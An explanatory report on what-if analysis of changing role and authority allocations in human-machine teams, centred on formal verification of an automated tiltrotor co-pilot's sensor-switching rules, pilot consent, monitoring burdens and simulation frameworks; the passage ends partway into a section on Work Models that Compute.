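# What-if analysis of role and responsibility changes in human-machine teams

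## Roles, authority and responsibility in human-machine teams

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machine agents whose work depends on each other and serves a common goal. Examples include airline pilots and their flight automation, and the operators of a nuclear power plant and the systems that can shut its reactor down. The designers of such a team decide which work goes to people and which to machines, and they revisit that decision when machines become more capable. What-if analysis lets them examine a new division of work before building it. Analysts change one or more role assignments in a model or a trial, hold the rest fixed, and compare the results that matter for safety.

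*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis et al., 2021) presents an automated co-pilot designed for a tiltrotor aircraft that carries passengers over a city. The aircraft gets its position from a satellite receiver (GPS), a laser scanner (lidar) and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's movements. Tall buildings can disrupt the GPS signal. When the GPS position drifts from the other two, the co-pilot warns the pilot and proposes switching to another sensor. It switches only if the pilot agrees.

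Suppose the designers now want the co-pilot to switch off a faulty sensor by itself. This is attractive because software compares three positions faster than a person can, and the pilot is busy landing the aircraft. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not try that version. In their scenarios, the pilot makes the final decision. Before building it, a team would have to find out what else in the cockpit changes when the pilot is no longer asked, and whether any of those changes makes the flight less safe.

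Some of them can be found with a little thought. Answering the co-pilot's question takes time, but it is also how the pilot learns that the GPS is wrong. The pilot needs to know this later, when a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the pilot has to choose another site and a route to it. The co-pilot can also be mistaken, because it treats a sensor as reliable if its position is close to that of at least one other. If two sensors drifted together, it would accept them and reject the good one. A pilot who can see the ground can refuse the change if the co-pilot has to ask for consent, but otherwise can at best reverse it after noticing it.

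### The terms

Function allocation is the design decision that assigns each piece of work to a person or a machine. It involves both authority, which is the assignment to carry out a task, and responsibility, which is accountability for the task's outcome. When one agent has authority for a task and another is responsible for its outcome, there is an authority-responsibility mismatch, and the responsible agent has to monitor the task. IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) give an example from air traffic control in *Computational Assessment of Different Air-Ground Function Allocations*. Flight crews receive the authority to keep their own spacing, while the controller on the ground stays responsible for a smooth flow of traffic. The controller no longer has to space the aircraft, but now has to monitor the spacing and step in if it goes wrong.

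IJtsma and colleagues distinguish autonomy from both authority and responsibility. By autonomy they mean an agent's ability to perform a function independently. The automated co-pilot could in principle change sensors unaided, but it lacks the authority to do so without the pilot's agreement. The designers could grant that authority with a modest change to the software, but the software would not determine who is responsible for a wrong switch. Pilots also use "authority" more broadly, to mean the right to make the final decision. In the narrower sense, making the final decision is a task that designers can assign like any other. The co-pilot is what NASA calls an increasingly autonomous system, meaning one with more autonomous functions than systems in use today.

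Moving a task from one team member to another also changes the coordination the team needs. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) separates taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is what the goal requires under any allocation. For example, the aircraft needs a trustworthy position whoever selects the sensor. Teamwork is the coordination that a particular allocation adds. In the original cockpit, it consists of a warning, a recommendation and a reply. After the change, it would consist of a notice that the switch has happened, monitoring by the pilot, and a way to reverse the switch. The taskwork is the same in both cockpits, so a designer who looks only at taskwork will conclude that the change removes one of the pilot's decisions and adds no work.

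### How a what-if analysis proceeds

What-if analyses use tools ranging from mathematical proof to flight simulators, but their steps are much the same. Analysts fix a baseline allocation, state the change, choose scenarios, choose safety measures, compare the results and record their assumptions. IJtsma and colleagues' computer simulation of aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport is a compact example of most of these steps.

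The baseline lists each task, the agent that performs it and the agent responsible for it. For Schiphol, the researchers listed 17 actions, from deploying the landing gear to working out the landing order, and described each one without reference to who performs it. They then created ten allocations by assigning actions to the ground or to the aircraft. Each action is carried out identically whichever agent has it, so any difference between two runs comes from the allocation alone. This makes the comparison less realistic, because a person and a computer seldom do a job in the same way.

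The change has to be stated precisely, because "Let the co-pilot handle the sensor" could mean several things on the scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA on work done between 2006 and 2010, reproduces the scale's ten levels. The existing co-pilot is at level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the pilot approves. At level 6, it announces the action in time for the pilot to stop it, so the pilot has to notice a message before a deadline. At level 7, it does the whole job and then reports, so the pilot has to know how to undo a switch that has already happened. At level 8, it reports only if the pilot asks, so the pilot has to think of asking.

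Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, describe the same ambiguity in a proposal for electric aircraft that take off vertically. These aircraft can be hard to control as they switch from wing lift to rotor lift, and earlier studies led to the idea of an automatic hover mode. The mode could engage by itself below a certain speed, set the rate at which the aircraft slows, or slow the aircraft to a hover at a given point. Some versions might require the pilot to check the displays often, and might make it harder for the pilot to understand what the aircraft is doing.

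The scenarios have to include abnormal ones. In the normal Schiphol run, the aircraft land in order of their distance from the runway. In the abnormal run, an aircraft that is not first in line has to land first, as a medical flight might, and the others have to take longer routes. Such runs matter because, according to Johnson, automation tends to work well in the conditions its designers expected and to fail abruptly or give little support outside them, when people need support most. An analysis limited to ordinary flights will therefore make almost any transfer of work to a machine look better than it is. Abnormal conditions can also come from the person. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, counts a delayed response from the pilot among the faults that her team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace considered for the automated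 co-pilot.

Accidents are too rare to count in most models and trials, so analysts measure things that may lead up to them. IJtsma and colleagues recorded which actions each agent had to perform and when, and how often one agent needed information that another had produced. Johnson's longer list includes interruptions by the automation, operation beyond the conditions the automation can handle, and how predictable the person's work remains. Analysts can only infer safety from these measures. For instance, IJtsma and colleagues remark that reducing a controller's task load may or may not be beneficial.

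A comparison of designs seldom has a clear winner. Pritchett and Feigh (2013), in *Human-Centered Automation as Effective Work Design*, work through an example and conclude that no single design can maximise every attribute people want from human-centred automation. It helps to decide beforehand which measures must not get worse. Otherwise, designers can pick whichever measure favours their proposal after seeing the results.

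Recording the assumptions helps later readers judge which conclusions the results support. The simulated agents at Schiphol act instantly, never make an error and never forget a task, and the model leaves out the monitoring and intervening that come with responsibility. Its results therefore show what an allocation would require of people, but not whether people could manage it or what effects a mismatch would have. Later simulations with the same software measured those effects.

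### The Fitts list and the idea of a swap

For decades designers could use a much shorter method, known as the Fitts list. It compares what people and machines each do better, and comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by a group under the psychologist Paul Fitts. Johnson treats the list as the historical basis of all later approaches.

| People do better at | Machines of 1951 do better at |
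|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals, and exerting great force with smoothness and precision |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Keeping large stores of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
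| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The list does not settle the sensor case, because it can be used to support either the original cockpit or the proposed one. It favours the machine for comparing three positions, which is computation, and the pilot for deciding whether to believe the result, which is judgement.

Some of the entries are also out of date. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, observe that modern automation in some cases matches or exceeds people at tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Updating the columns would not answer the main objection, which is that designers who allocate tasks by comparing abilities tend to assume that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. Sidney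 Dekker and David Woods called this assumption a myth of substitution in 2002. In their view, a machine that takes over a task changes the work around it and gives the people who remain new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated.

In Johnson's account of the flight deck, designers gave the automation almost everything it could do in normal flight and left the pilots with an unplanned mix of remaining duties. Pilots have to detect and handle abnormal situations, and they have to reformat air traffic instructions for entry into the flight management computer. Automation reduced their manual work but added mental work. Johnson cites a 1989 study by Earl Wiener in which pilots' overall workload increased in an aircraft with advanced automation. The added work also tends to come when pilots are already busy, because automation often needs the most attention in abnormal conditions,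 a problem researchers call clumsy automation.

Neogi and colleagues make a related criticism, that lists of this kind treat human abilities as constants. They include no theory of why people do well or badly at something, so a designer cannot use them to estimate the effect of a better display or a different mix of duties. The lists also compare the person with the machine without addressing how the two work together.

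### Monitoring

Much of the work that automation leaves to people is monitoring. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as ironic that designers who automate a process because they think people are unreliable then leave a person to monitor it and take over when it fails. Johnson, citing Bainbridge and several other researchers, notes that designers keep giving people this job despite consistent findings that people are ineffective at it.

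People have to keep judging whether automation is behaving correctly because they remain responsible for what it does after authority passes to it. Johnson explains that this holds unless the automation has proved safe in all foreseeable conditions. When people have no solid basis for judging, they rely on trust, and they trust the automation too much or too little. Others then class the misplaced trust as human error, although it results from how authority and responsibility were allocated. In 1985, Woods identified a harsher situation, the responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person is responsible for the outcome but may be unable to judge what the machine is doing or to override it.

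Johnson sees a mismatch of this kind in the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 at Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Two waypoints shared a one-letter code. The pilots selected the wrong one, and the aircraft followed the resulting route into mountains. The flight management computer had the authority to manage the path, but the pilots were still responsible for checking it against the terrain. They did not check it, either because other tasks competed for their attention or because they trusted the computer too much. We cannot tell which from a single accident, and the ambiguous code would have been a hazard under many allocations of authority and responsibility.

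The sensor proposal could put a pilot in a similar situation. If the pilot is still responsible for navigation, he or she is responsible for a sensor switch made without consent. To carry that responsibility, the pilot needs a display that shows all three positions and a control that restores the old sensor. The proposal to let the co-pilot act alone included neither, and both give the pilot more to attend to.

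Whether added monitoring always counts against an allocation is less settled than Johnson's summary suggests. Neogi and colleagues point out that the 1951 report calls people poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. They distinguish failures caused by fixed limits of human cognition from failures caused by tools, tasks and surroundings that suit people badly. How an analyst treats a mismatch depends on which kind predominates. If people monitor badly by nature, an allocation gets worse in proportion to the monitoring it adds, and the number of monitoring tasks is a useful measure. If design is mostly to blame, that number means little until the analyst specifies what the monitor can see, what else the monitor has to do, and whether the role involves any activity besides watching. Evidence that people have monitored particular systems badly fits both explanations, because the displays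 they used may have contributed. It is safer for a design team to describe the new monitoring task in as much detail as the reassigned task.

### Requirements for a workable allocation

Feigh and Pritchett set conditions for the whole allocation instead of asking who is better at a task. Each agent must be capable of each function it receives, and of all its functions taken together, including the teamwork. The Fitts list helps only with single functions. A pilot may be able to fly an approach, answer the radio and check a sensor change, but not all in the same half minute.

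Designers can often judge a single function on paper, but the combined load is harder to judge because it depends on when things happen and who is waiting for whom. Feigh and Pritchett note that many important attributes of an allocation appear only in the detailed dynamics of a simulation or real operations, particularly where agents interact closely. *Modeling human automation function allocation*, the companion paper, therefore combines static analysis with simulations over time. IJtsma and colleagues examine one such attribute, which they call coherence. Tasks that use the same information belong together, because agents who split them may have to wait for each other and must exchange a good deal of information.

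Feigh and Pritchett also want designers to make the allocation deliberately and before the technologies and interfaces exist, when a team can still trade one attribute against another. IJtsma and colleagues regard trials with human operators as the right final test, but these trials come so late that a bad result may require changes to the entire concept or to technology the developers have already paid for.

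### What designers cannot yet predict

Early analysis requires predictive methods, but many of the available ones only describe. Dickerson and colleagues reviewed work on function allocation since 1983, the year of the research that underlies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance. They screened 8,729 titles, followed up reference lists, and ended with 123 sources. About 39% of these were qualitative, offering criteria that describe different divisions of work without measuring anything. Another 27% mixed description with measurement, and 24% were quantitative, often with a model or simulation of the operation. The reviewers found no meaningful relation between the type of method and its year, so the field has not moved steadily from description to measurement. Their percentages are only approximate for the whole field, because they set aside the results of any keyword that returned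 more than 1,000 hits, relying on the reference lists to recover the missed sources. They also excluded research on driving, where much of the work on shared control has taken place.

The reviewed papers overwhelmingly favour moderate automation, which Dickerson and colleagues place at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Applying this advice to the sensor would preserve the pilot's consent or at least a veto. The designers would still have to decide how many seconds the pilot has to veto, and what to do if the pilot is talking to a controller when the message appears.

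Neogi and colleagues write that there is little research that would let designers fully predict the effect of changing the roles and responsibilities of people and machines, especially in conditions that nobody foresaw or planned for. One reason is that researchers know more about how people fail than about how they succeed. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 report by a US aviation working group on major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those incidents, and in over 45% of these cases the crew had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction. Because the sample includes only successful rescues, it does not show how often pilots fail in such situations. However, a baseline compiled from written procedures would omit what the pilots did when no procedure existed. Analysts who compare a role change against that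 baseline could therefore miss that the change removes the time or knowledge that made the rescue possible.

NASA funded three teams between 2021 and 2024 to study the safety of new divisions of work between people and machines. Pennsylvania State University and Iowa State University worked on simulated monitoring and on hazard analysis. Collins Aerospace worked with the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies on formal proofs about a pilot and an automated co-pilot. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on hazards that arise when several controllers share authority.

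## Formal models of the team: proving what holds after a role change

AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems), a framework from the group led by Collins Aerospace, represents the pilot, the automated co-pilot and the sensors in one mathematical model. Software then uses formal proof to check whether the human-machine team as a whole has the properties its designers want. A proof covers every sequence of events that the model allows, whereas a simulator trial samples only a few of the ways a flight could go. To assess a change in who makes which decisions, designers can edit the model and run the proofs again, long before there is a cockpit to test.

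Bhattacharyya and colleagues worked in four phases. They first wrote scenarios and derived requirements from them. They then modelled the whole cockpit and proved properties of the model. Next, they programmed the co-pilot and connected it to a flight simulator. Finally, they ran the scenarios and used a second proof tool to check the co-pilot's program against its requirements.

### From crew procedures to contracts

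The roles came from crew resource management, the collaboration training that airlines give two-pilot crews. The co-pilot follows two of its rules. A crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement, and the pilot in command listens to the others but makes the final decision. A co-pilot that detects a bad sensor therefore has to present what it found and receive the pilot's decision, so the interface needs a message from the co-pilot and a reply from the pilot.

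The researchers modeled the cockpit in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL), a standard language for describing the components of embedded computer systems and their connections. The model has components for the pilot, the co-pilot, the three position sensors and a weight-on-wheels sensor, which detects that the aircraft has landed. After that point, it is too late to abort the landing.

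They then wrote assume-guarantee contracts for the components. These contracts formally state what a component may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. The Assume Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE) is the tool that works with them. According to the developers' description, Loonwerks' *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*, it proves properties of one layer of a system from the contracts of the components beneath it. Because it does not need to examine how each component works inside, the proofs stay manageable for large systems.

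The contract that matters most for the sensor case governs when the co-pilot may change sensors. Time in the model advances in steps. Let a(t) be the sensor in use at step t, and r(t) the sensor that the co-pilot recommends at that step. The rule is:

- If the co-pilot recommended a sensor at the previous step, and the pilot now agrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, then a(t) = r(t − 1).
- Otherwise, a(t) = a(t − 1).

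AGREE proves properties by k-induction. It checks that a property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it has held for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. Together, these checks cover flights of any length. If the property can fail, the tool can produce a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps with the value of every variable at each one. AGREE can also check whether a single component's guarantees conflict, which is useful after a role change. For example, if a designer adds "the co-pilot switches by itself" but forgets to delete "the sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees", no co-pilot could satisfy both guarantees.

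Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved nine properties of the whole team in this way. One is that the co-pilot does not change the sensor in use if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

### What a guarantee about a pilot means

The pilot's contract also contains guarantees. When the co-pilot reports that a sensor is unreliable, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" at the next step, and only then. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that they cannot place requirements on a person, and they use the guarantee to record the behaviour they expect. This expected behaviour is a premise of the proof, so what AGREE proves about the team applies only if the co-pilot keeps its contract and the pilot behaves as expected.

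As worded, the guarantee leaves the pilot free to agree or disagree, so the results hold whether the pilot chooses well or badly. But it gives the pilot no way to object to a sensor that the co-pilot considers reliable. It also makes one of the nine team properties, that the pilot responds to alerts, little more than a restatement of the premise.

The interface can enforce some of the model's assumptions about the pilot, though it cannot make a busy pilot answer a question. One assumption it could enforce is that the pilot commands an aborted landing only during the landing phase. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that a display could grey out the option at other times.

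### From contracts to a working co-pilot

The co-pilot is written in Soar, a framework for building agents that choose actions by applying rules to the current situation. For example, if the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9, a rule proposes the takeoff action. The rules fall into seven groups, including error detection, landing and aborted landing. A separate Java program does the calculations, such as measuring how far apart the sensors' positions are and finding routes that avoid populated areas.

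The researchers connected both programs to X-Plane, a flight simulator, with a model of the AW609 tiltrotor. They ran two scenarios, chosen so that the machine notices the problem first in one and the person does in the other. In the unreliable-sensor scenario, a test screen adds an error to the GPS position, and the pilot accepts or rejects the co-pilot's warning. In the aborted-landing scenario, the damaged vehicle is on the pad, and the pilot's command to call off the landing brings up a checklist. The co-pilot reminds the pilot that GPS is unreliable, works out routes to other sites, and presents the best one with its reasons. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

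A simulator run can reveal that the co-pilot breaks its contract, but cannot prove that it never will. To make such a proof possible, the researchers wrote a translator that converts the Soar rules into the language of nuXmv, a model checker, which automatically searches a formal model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated property. Like Soar, the translated co-pilot alternates between two states. In one it selects a rule from those whose conditions are met, and in the other it applies that rule.

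They ran 24 queries in nuXmv for the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. Some tested whether the co-pilot could reach a given state, and others whether a limit always held, such as a throttle setting no higher than 1.0. A third kind tested responses to events, for example that a GPS error over the limit must eventually lead the co-pilot to mark the sensor as unreliable. The sensor queries took between 6 and 67 steps of execution, and the landing queries between 44 and 140.

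### The errors they found

Modelling, proof and simulation together exposed nine errors. Five were in the co-pilot's design:

- It had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the Java side was handling the reply.
- It ignored the pilot's selection after an aborted landing.
- It did not reset the abort command after dealing with it.
- Its throttle rules covered values above and below 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle setting could rise past its maximum.
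- It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it.

Two more errors were in the translation from Soar to nuXmv, and another was a misplaced parenthesis in the requirement for choosing the recommended sensor. The last was in the expectations of the pilot, who selected a new landing site one step too late in the model.

At least three of the nine concern the exchange between pilot and co-pilot, which a role change alters, so the method seems to target the right part of the design. It is harder to judge how much the method adds to ordinary testing, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not compare the two. Ordinary testing might have caught the runaway throttle just as well.

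One of the translation errors made nuXmv prove properties that should have failed. Soar does not require programmers to declare variable types, so the translator has to infer them, and one declaration was wrong. The researchers became suspicious because the proofs succeeded immediately. A team that hopes its design is safe has little reason to question a successful proof, so it helps to include some properties that the team knows are false.

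The researchers found the missing reliability check when they compared their two models. They had designed the Soar agent in parallel with the AADL model, and the two no longer matched. For example, the contract refers to a recommended sensor, but the agent has no such concept. AGREE properties can also easily refer to the previous step, while nuXmv properties are mostly about what happens next, so the researchers translated the intent of each requirement into its closest equivalent. This leaves a gap in the argument, because AGREE's conclusions depend on the co-pilot satisfying its AGREE contract, and nuXmv checked something slightly different. The researchers recommend building the agent from the architecture model and keeping the two consistent. Anyone who tests a role change has to edit both models, or the proofs will apply to different versions of the cockpit.

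Another of their lessons was that the Soar agent should make the decisions a human co-pilot would make, leaving the calculations to the Java program. At first the Java program compared the sensor errors, but the researchers moved that check into the agent. The move also helps verification, because the translator covers only the Soar rules and nuXmv cannot examine a decision made in the Java code.

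### What if the co-pilot switches by itself?

In 2025 Neogi and colleagues wrote that the framework "allowed for 'what if' scenarios to be run" on changes to roles and responsibilities, but they gave no worked result. The framework also gave requirements engineers, agent designers and proof specialists a common model in which to catch conflicting assumptions, and safety assessors can use it too. Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave the co-pilot more authority over the sensors in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, but they did not compare the new allocation with the old one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not publish a before-and-after comparison either.

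The following what-if is this report's own illustration and applies the published contracts by hand, without running AGREE. Under the 2021 rule, the baseline, the sensor in use changes only if the pilot agrees. In the changed version, the co-pilot switches sensors alone and then informs the pilot, who no longer replies. The contract simplifies to a(t) = r(t − 1) if the co-pilot recommended a sensor at the previous step, and a(t) = a(t − 1) otherwise. The sensors, the reliability test and the way the co-pilot picks its recommendation stay the same.

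| Team property proved in 2021 | After the change |
|---|---|
| 1. The pilot responds to alerts about unreliable sensors | Fails |
| 2. GPS is never the only reliable sensor | Holds |
| 3. Lidar is never the only reliable sensor | Holds |
| 4. The inertial unit is never the only reliable sensor | Holds |
| 5. Unless the sensor in use becomes unreliable, the co-pilot recommends keeping it | Holds |
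| 6. If the pilot agrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the recommended one replaces it | Empty |
| 7. If the pilot disagrees, the sensor in use stays | Empty |
| 8. An unreliable sensor is in use only if the pilot disagreed, it has just become unreliable, or no reliable one was available | Holds, but needs restating |
| 9. The sensor in use is one of those on board | Holds |

Property 1 fails as soon as any sensor becomes unreliable, because the pilot does not answer. The designers could replace it with a requirement that the pilot acknowledge each switch, which would preserve the crew resource management rule that information needs an acknowledgement.

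Properties 6 and 7 are more misleading. Each applies only when the pilot gives an answer that the pilot no longer gives. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition never occurs counts as true, so AGREE would report both as proved. Property 7 is the pilot's veto, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues use as their example of a safety requirement. A designer who reran the proofs and counted the successes would see it pass even though the pilot no longer has a veto. To catch this, analysts can use AGREE to try to prove that the pilot never disagrees. If the proof succeeds, any property that applies only when the pilot disagrees is true only because its condition never occurs.

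The pilot's disagreement can no longer keep an unreliable sensor in use, so the designers can delete that exception from Property 8 and prove a stronger statement.

The pilot would need a control to undo a bad switch, and this control requires a new property in the contract that states how long the pilot's choice stands. Otherwise, if the pilot restored GPS while the co-pilot still classified it as unreliable, the co-pilot would follow the new rule and switch away from it again one step later.

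The model omits the main reason for the change, the co-pilot's speed. In the baseline, the contract assumes that the pilot answers promptly, one step after the alert, and the switch takes effect at that same step. The switch takes effect equally soon in the new version, so the model shows no gain in speed. The model also omits the value of the pilot's judgement, since no property depends on whether the pilot's answer is right.

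### Two sensors with the same error

That omission hides the hazard of two sensors drifting together. The co-pilot treats a sensor as reliable if its position matches that of at least one other sensor, within horizontal and vertical thresholds that depend on height above the ground. Any match makes both sensors reliable, so there is never just one reliable sensor, which is why properties 2 to 4 hold.

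Suppose the horizontal threshold is 20 metres, and GPS is in use and correct. Someone has loaded the same wrong starting position into the lidar system and the inertial unit, so both place the aircraft 60 metres east of where it is. Their positions match, so the co-pilot counts both as reliable. The GPS position is 60 metres from both, so the co-pilot counts GPS as unreliable and recommends lidar.

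In the original cockpit, the co-pilot now asks the pilot. A pilot who can see the landing pad can disagree, which keeps GPS in use. In the changed cockpit, lidar replaces GPS at the next step, and the aircraft steers for a point 60 metres west of the pad. Properties 2 to 5, 8 and 9 still hold. "Reliable" in this model means only that a sensor agrees with another sensor. The 2025 version by Ganeriwala and colleagues likewise represents sensor errors as differences between pairs of sensors. Without a variable for the aircraft's true position, nobody can state the property that matters, which is that the sensor in use gives a position close to the true one.

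Pilot consent helps in fewer cases than this example suggests. If GPS shares an error with lidar or with the inertial unit, the co-pilot considers GPS reliable and keeps it in both cockpits, and the pilot's contract provides no way to reject it. When GPS is in use, consent therefore helps in only one of the three possible sensor pairings. Even then, the pilot has to doubt a message that is plausible because GPS often fails between tall buildings.

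Safety engineers can express the difference using minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of faults that is enough to cause a failure, and from which no fault can be removed without making it insufficient. For the lidar and inertial pairing, the minimal cut set in the original cockpit is a shared sensor error together with a pilot who wrongly agrees, while in the changed cockpit it is the shared error alone.

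Existing tools can support this analysis if someone thinks of the fault. *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (2022) reviews a method in which analysts inject faults into an AADL design model. An active fault changes a component's output, and the tools then find the minimal cut sets and calculate the probability of combinations of faults. An analyst who treated the lidar and inertial faults as independent would multiply two small probabilities and get a reassuringly low probability. *Safety Annex for the Architecture Analysis and Design Language* (Stewart, Liu and colleagues, 2018) provides for dependent faults, such as failures correlated by the system's physical layout. In the slides for their 2025 paper, Neogi and colleagues also urge designers of new human-machine teams to consider common-cause failures carefully. The published sensor scenario would not have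 exposed this hazard, because it assumes that GPS is the faulty sensor and that the other two are more dependable.

### A pilot who does not answer

The strongest objection to these proofs is that the contract assumes the pilot will answer in time. A pilot who is talking to a controller, or has not noticed the message, may answer late or never, and then everything AGREE derived from that assumption is in doubt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left this case for future work.

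One way to address this is to model the pilot's silence as a fault, which the researchers did with AMASE, a tool that extends AGREE with safety analysis. Besides the delayed response that Davis mentions, they examined the case of no response, which Ganeriwala and colleagues describe. When they allowed the pilot component to stay neutral during an active alert, two requirements failed. The first, that the pilot responds, fails by definition. The second was property 8. In its two-step counterexample, the sensor in use is unreliable at both steps and a reliable one is available at the first, but the co-pilot keeps using the unreliable sensor because the pilot does not reply.

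This result shows which properties depend on the pilot responding promptly. It also supports the what-if change, since a co-pilot that switches without the pilot would not get stuck in this way. The original cockpit is vulnerable to a pilot who does not respond, and the changed one to a shared sensor error.

Ganeriwala and colleagues chose something in between. Their newer co-pilot still asks the pilot first, but it switches by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold. This takes it from level 5 to roughly level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They write that the pilot retains ultimate authority over final decisions, but under this rule the pilot keeps that authority only by answering in time. The shared-error hazard also returns whenever the pilot does not respond, which is most likely when the pilot is busy with another problem.

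They do not explain why they chose five seconds, and they report no proof that the team properties hold with the timeout in place. Property 8 would probably need another exception, because an unreliable sensor can now remain in use while the co-pilot waits. Their evidence for the new behaviour comes from an unstated number of X-Plane runs without pilot input, in which the co-pilot switched sensors when necessary.

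Another reply is to test the guarantee with real people, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose doing in a simulation with a human operator. If pilots in such a trial answered nearly every alert in time, the guarantee would be a reasonable premise for those conditions, and the fault analysis could use the rate of missed alerts as a probability. Neither they nor Ganeriwala and colleagues publish such measurements, so the pilot's contract remains a design assumption with no data to support it.

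A more ambitious approach would replace the pilot's one-line guarantee with a model of how people think. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) took a step toward this in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*. They built three small models in both Soar and ACT-R, a framework designed to simulate human cognition, and translated them by hand into input for nuXmv. The tasks were choosing between eating and drinking, recalling which person was in which place, and measuring out water with two jugs. They did not run the automated verification, and they found the hand translation tedious and error-prone. They also left out ACT-R's random variation in memory retrieval and left response times to future work, though a realistic model of a late or forgetful pilot would need both.

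### A co-pilot that learns

Role changes can also happen gradually, after the design is finished. The project gave the co-pilot a learning function that adapts its alerts to the pilot's preferences. Ganeriwala and colleagues divide sensor errors into four ranges. The co-pilot never alerts the pilot in the normal range and always does in the safety range. In the two ranges between them, it receives a reward when the pilot accepts an alert and a penalty when the pilot rejects one, so it becomes more likely to repeat accepted alerts.

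A script played the pilot during training. Neogi and colleagues ran 50 trials and tracked the scores the co-pilot gave to each action. After about 35 trials, the score for alerting had settled near 1.70 and the score for staying quiet near −1.60. The result was sensitive to the initial values, and other stopping rules could have produced different thresholds. Neogi and colleagues conclude that ending the training "is more an art than a science". They also report fewer false alarms when the co-pilot learned separate preferences for different types of error and different phases of flight.

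It is less clear from the published example whether the co-pilot learned the right preferences. Ganeriwala and colleagues describe a pilot who wants low-level warnings about lidar but not about the inertial unit. The scores they then describe indicate the opposite preferences, with 0.95 in favour of low-level warnings for the inertial unit and −1.00 for lidar. They do not explain the discrepancy.

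Davis states that the team proved each requirement again for the learning co-pilot. This was possible partly because the architecture model leaves out the learning. The model contains the exchange of alerts and replies and the fixed rules for the normal and safety ranges, but not how a reply changes the likelihood of a later alert. The proofs therefore apply whatever the co-pilot learns in the middle ranges. This is a sensible way to contain a component that nobody can fully predict, and it works as long as the designers set the boundaries of the safety range correctly.

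The middle ranges still matter for a what-if analysis. A pilot who rejects several alerts during quiet flights trains the co-pilot to stop giving them, and then gets less warning when a sensor slowly degrades. No designer has reassigned a task, but the co-pilot now controls more of what the pilot gets to know. The interface partly compensates by showing the learned preferences as coloured bars, red where the co-pilot will alert and green where it will not. A second pilot taking over would need to read those bars before relying on the alerts. Ganeriwala and colleagues list adapting to different pilots as future work.

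### Events outside the model

A proof covers only the behaviour that the modeller includes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave nuXmv a template of how the aircraft behaves, including the relation between throttle and altitude and the thresholds for sensor errors. When they ran the checks without it, nuXmv produced counterexamples. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle, which they could safely exclude. In another, the sensors went wrong and recovered before the co-pilot had diagnosed the problem. This one may belong in the analysis, because GPS reception could plausibly come and go as an aircraft passes between buildings. The choice of what to exclude matters more after a role change. If the co-pilot switches without waiting for the pilot's answer, a sensor that fails and recovers every few seconds could make it switch back and forth.

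Neogi and colleagues also warn in their slides against treating one model as the single source of truth, because an error in it reaches every analysis that uses it. If the designers, the proof specialists and the safety assessors all take "reliable" to mean "consistent with another sensor", none of them is likely to notice the shared-error case. The Iowa State researchers funded by the same NASA programme concluded that proofs cannot support a claim of safety if the model omits a safety-critical scenario, and developed STPA+, a form of hazard analysis, to look for such omissions.

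## Simulating the work under different allocations

The AHMIIAS proofs do not account for other tasks that may occupy the pilot when an alert arrives. Work Models that Compute (WMC) is a simulation framework that models work separately from the agents who do it. It runs through an operation and logs what each agent has to do and when. Analysts can then give a task to a different agent, rerun the same flight, and see who became busier and when.

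Designers of air traffic concepts usually consult experienced controllers and pilots. In *Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility*, a 2016 thesis unconnected with AHMIIAS, Raunak Bhattacharyya argues that their experience may not apply to a way of working that nobody has tried. Many effects are also hard to foresee because they come from the interaction of many tasks. For instance, when arriving aircraft each keep their own distance from the one in front, the second crew has to respond to the aircraft ahead, so its tasks come at different times from the first crew's.

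### Actions, resources and agents

A WMC model has three kinds of parts. A resource is one item of information about the world, such as an aircraft's airspeed or its distance from the runway. An action is a piece of work that one agent does at one point in time. It reads some resources and changes others. For example, the action "control airspeed" in Johnson's model of a flight deck reads the airspeed and sets a new one. Each action also has rules for when it has to happen. In the Schiphol model, the landing gear comes down below 2,000 feet, so if an aircraft descends early, the agent in charge of the gear has to act early too.

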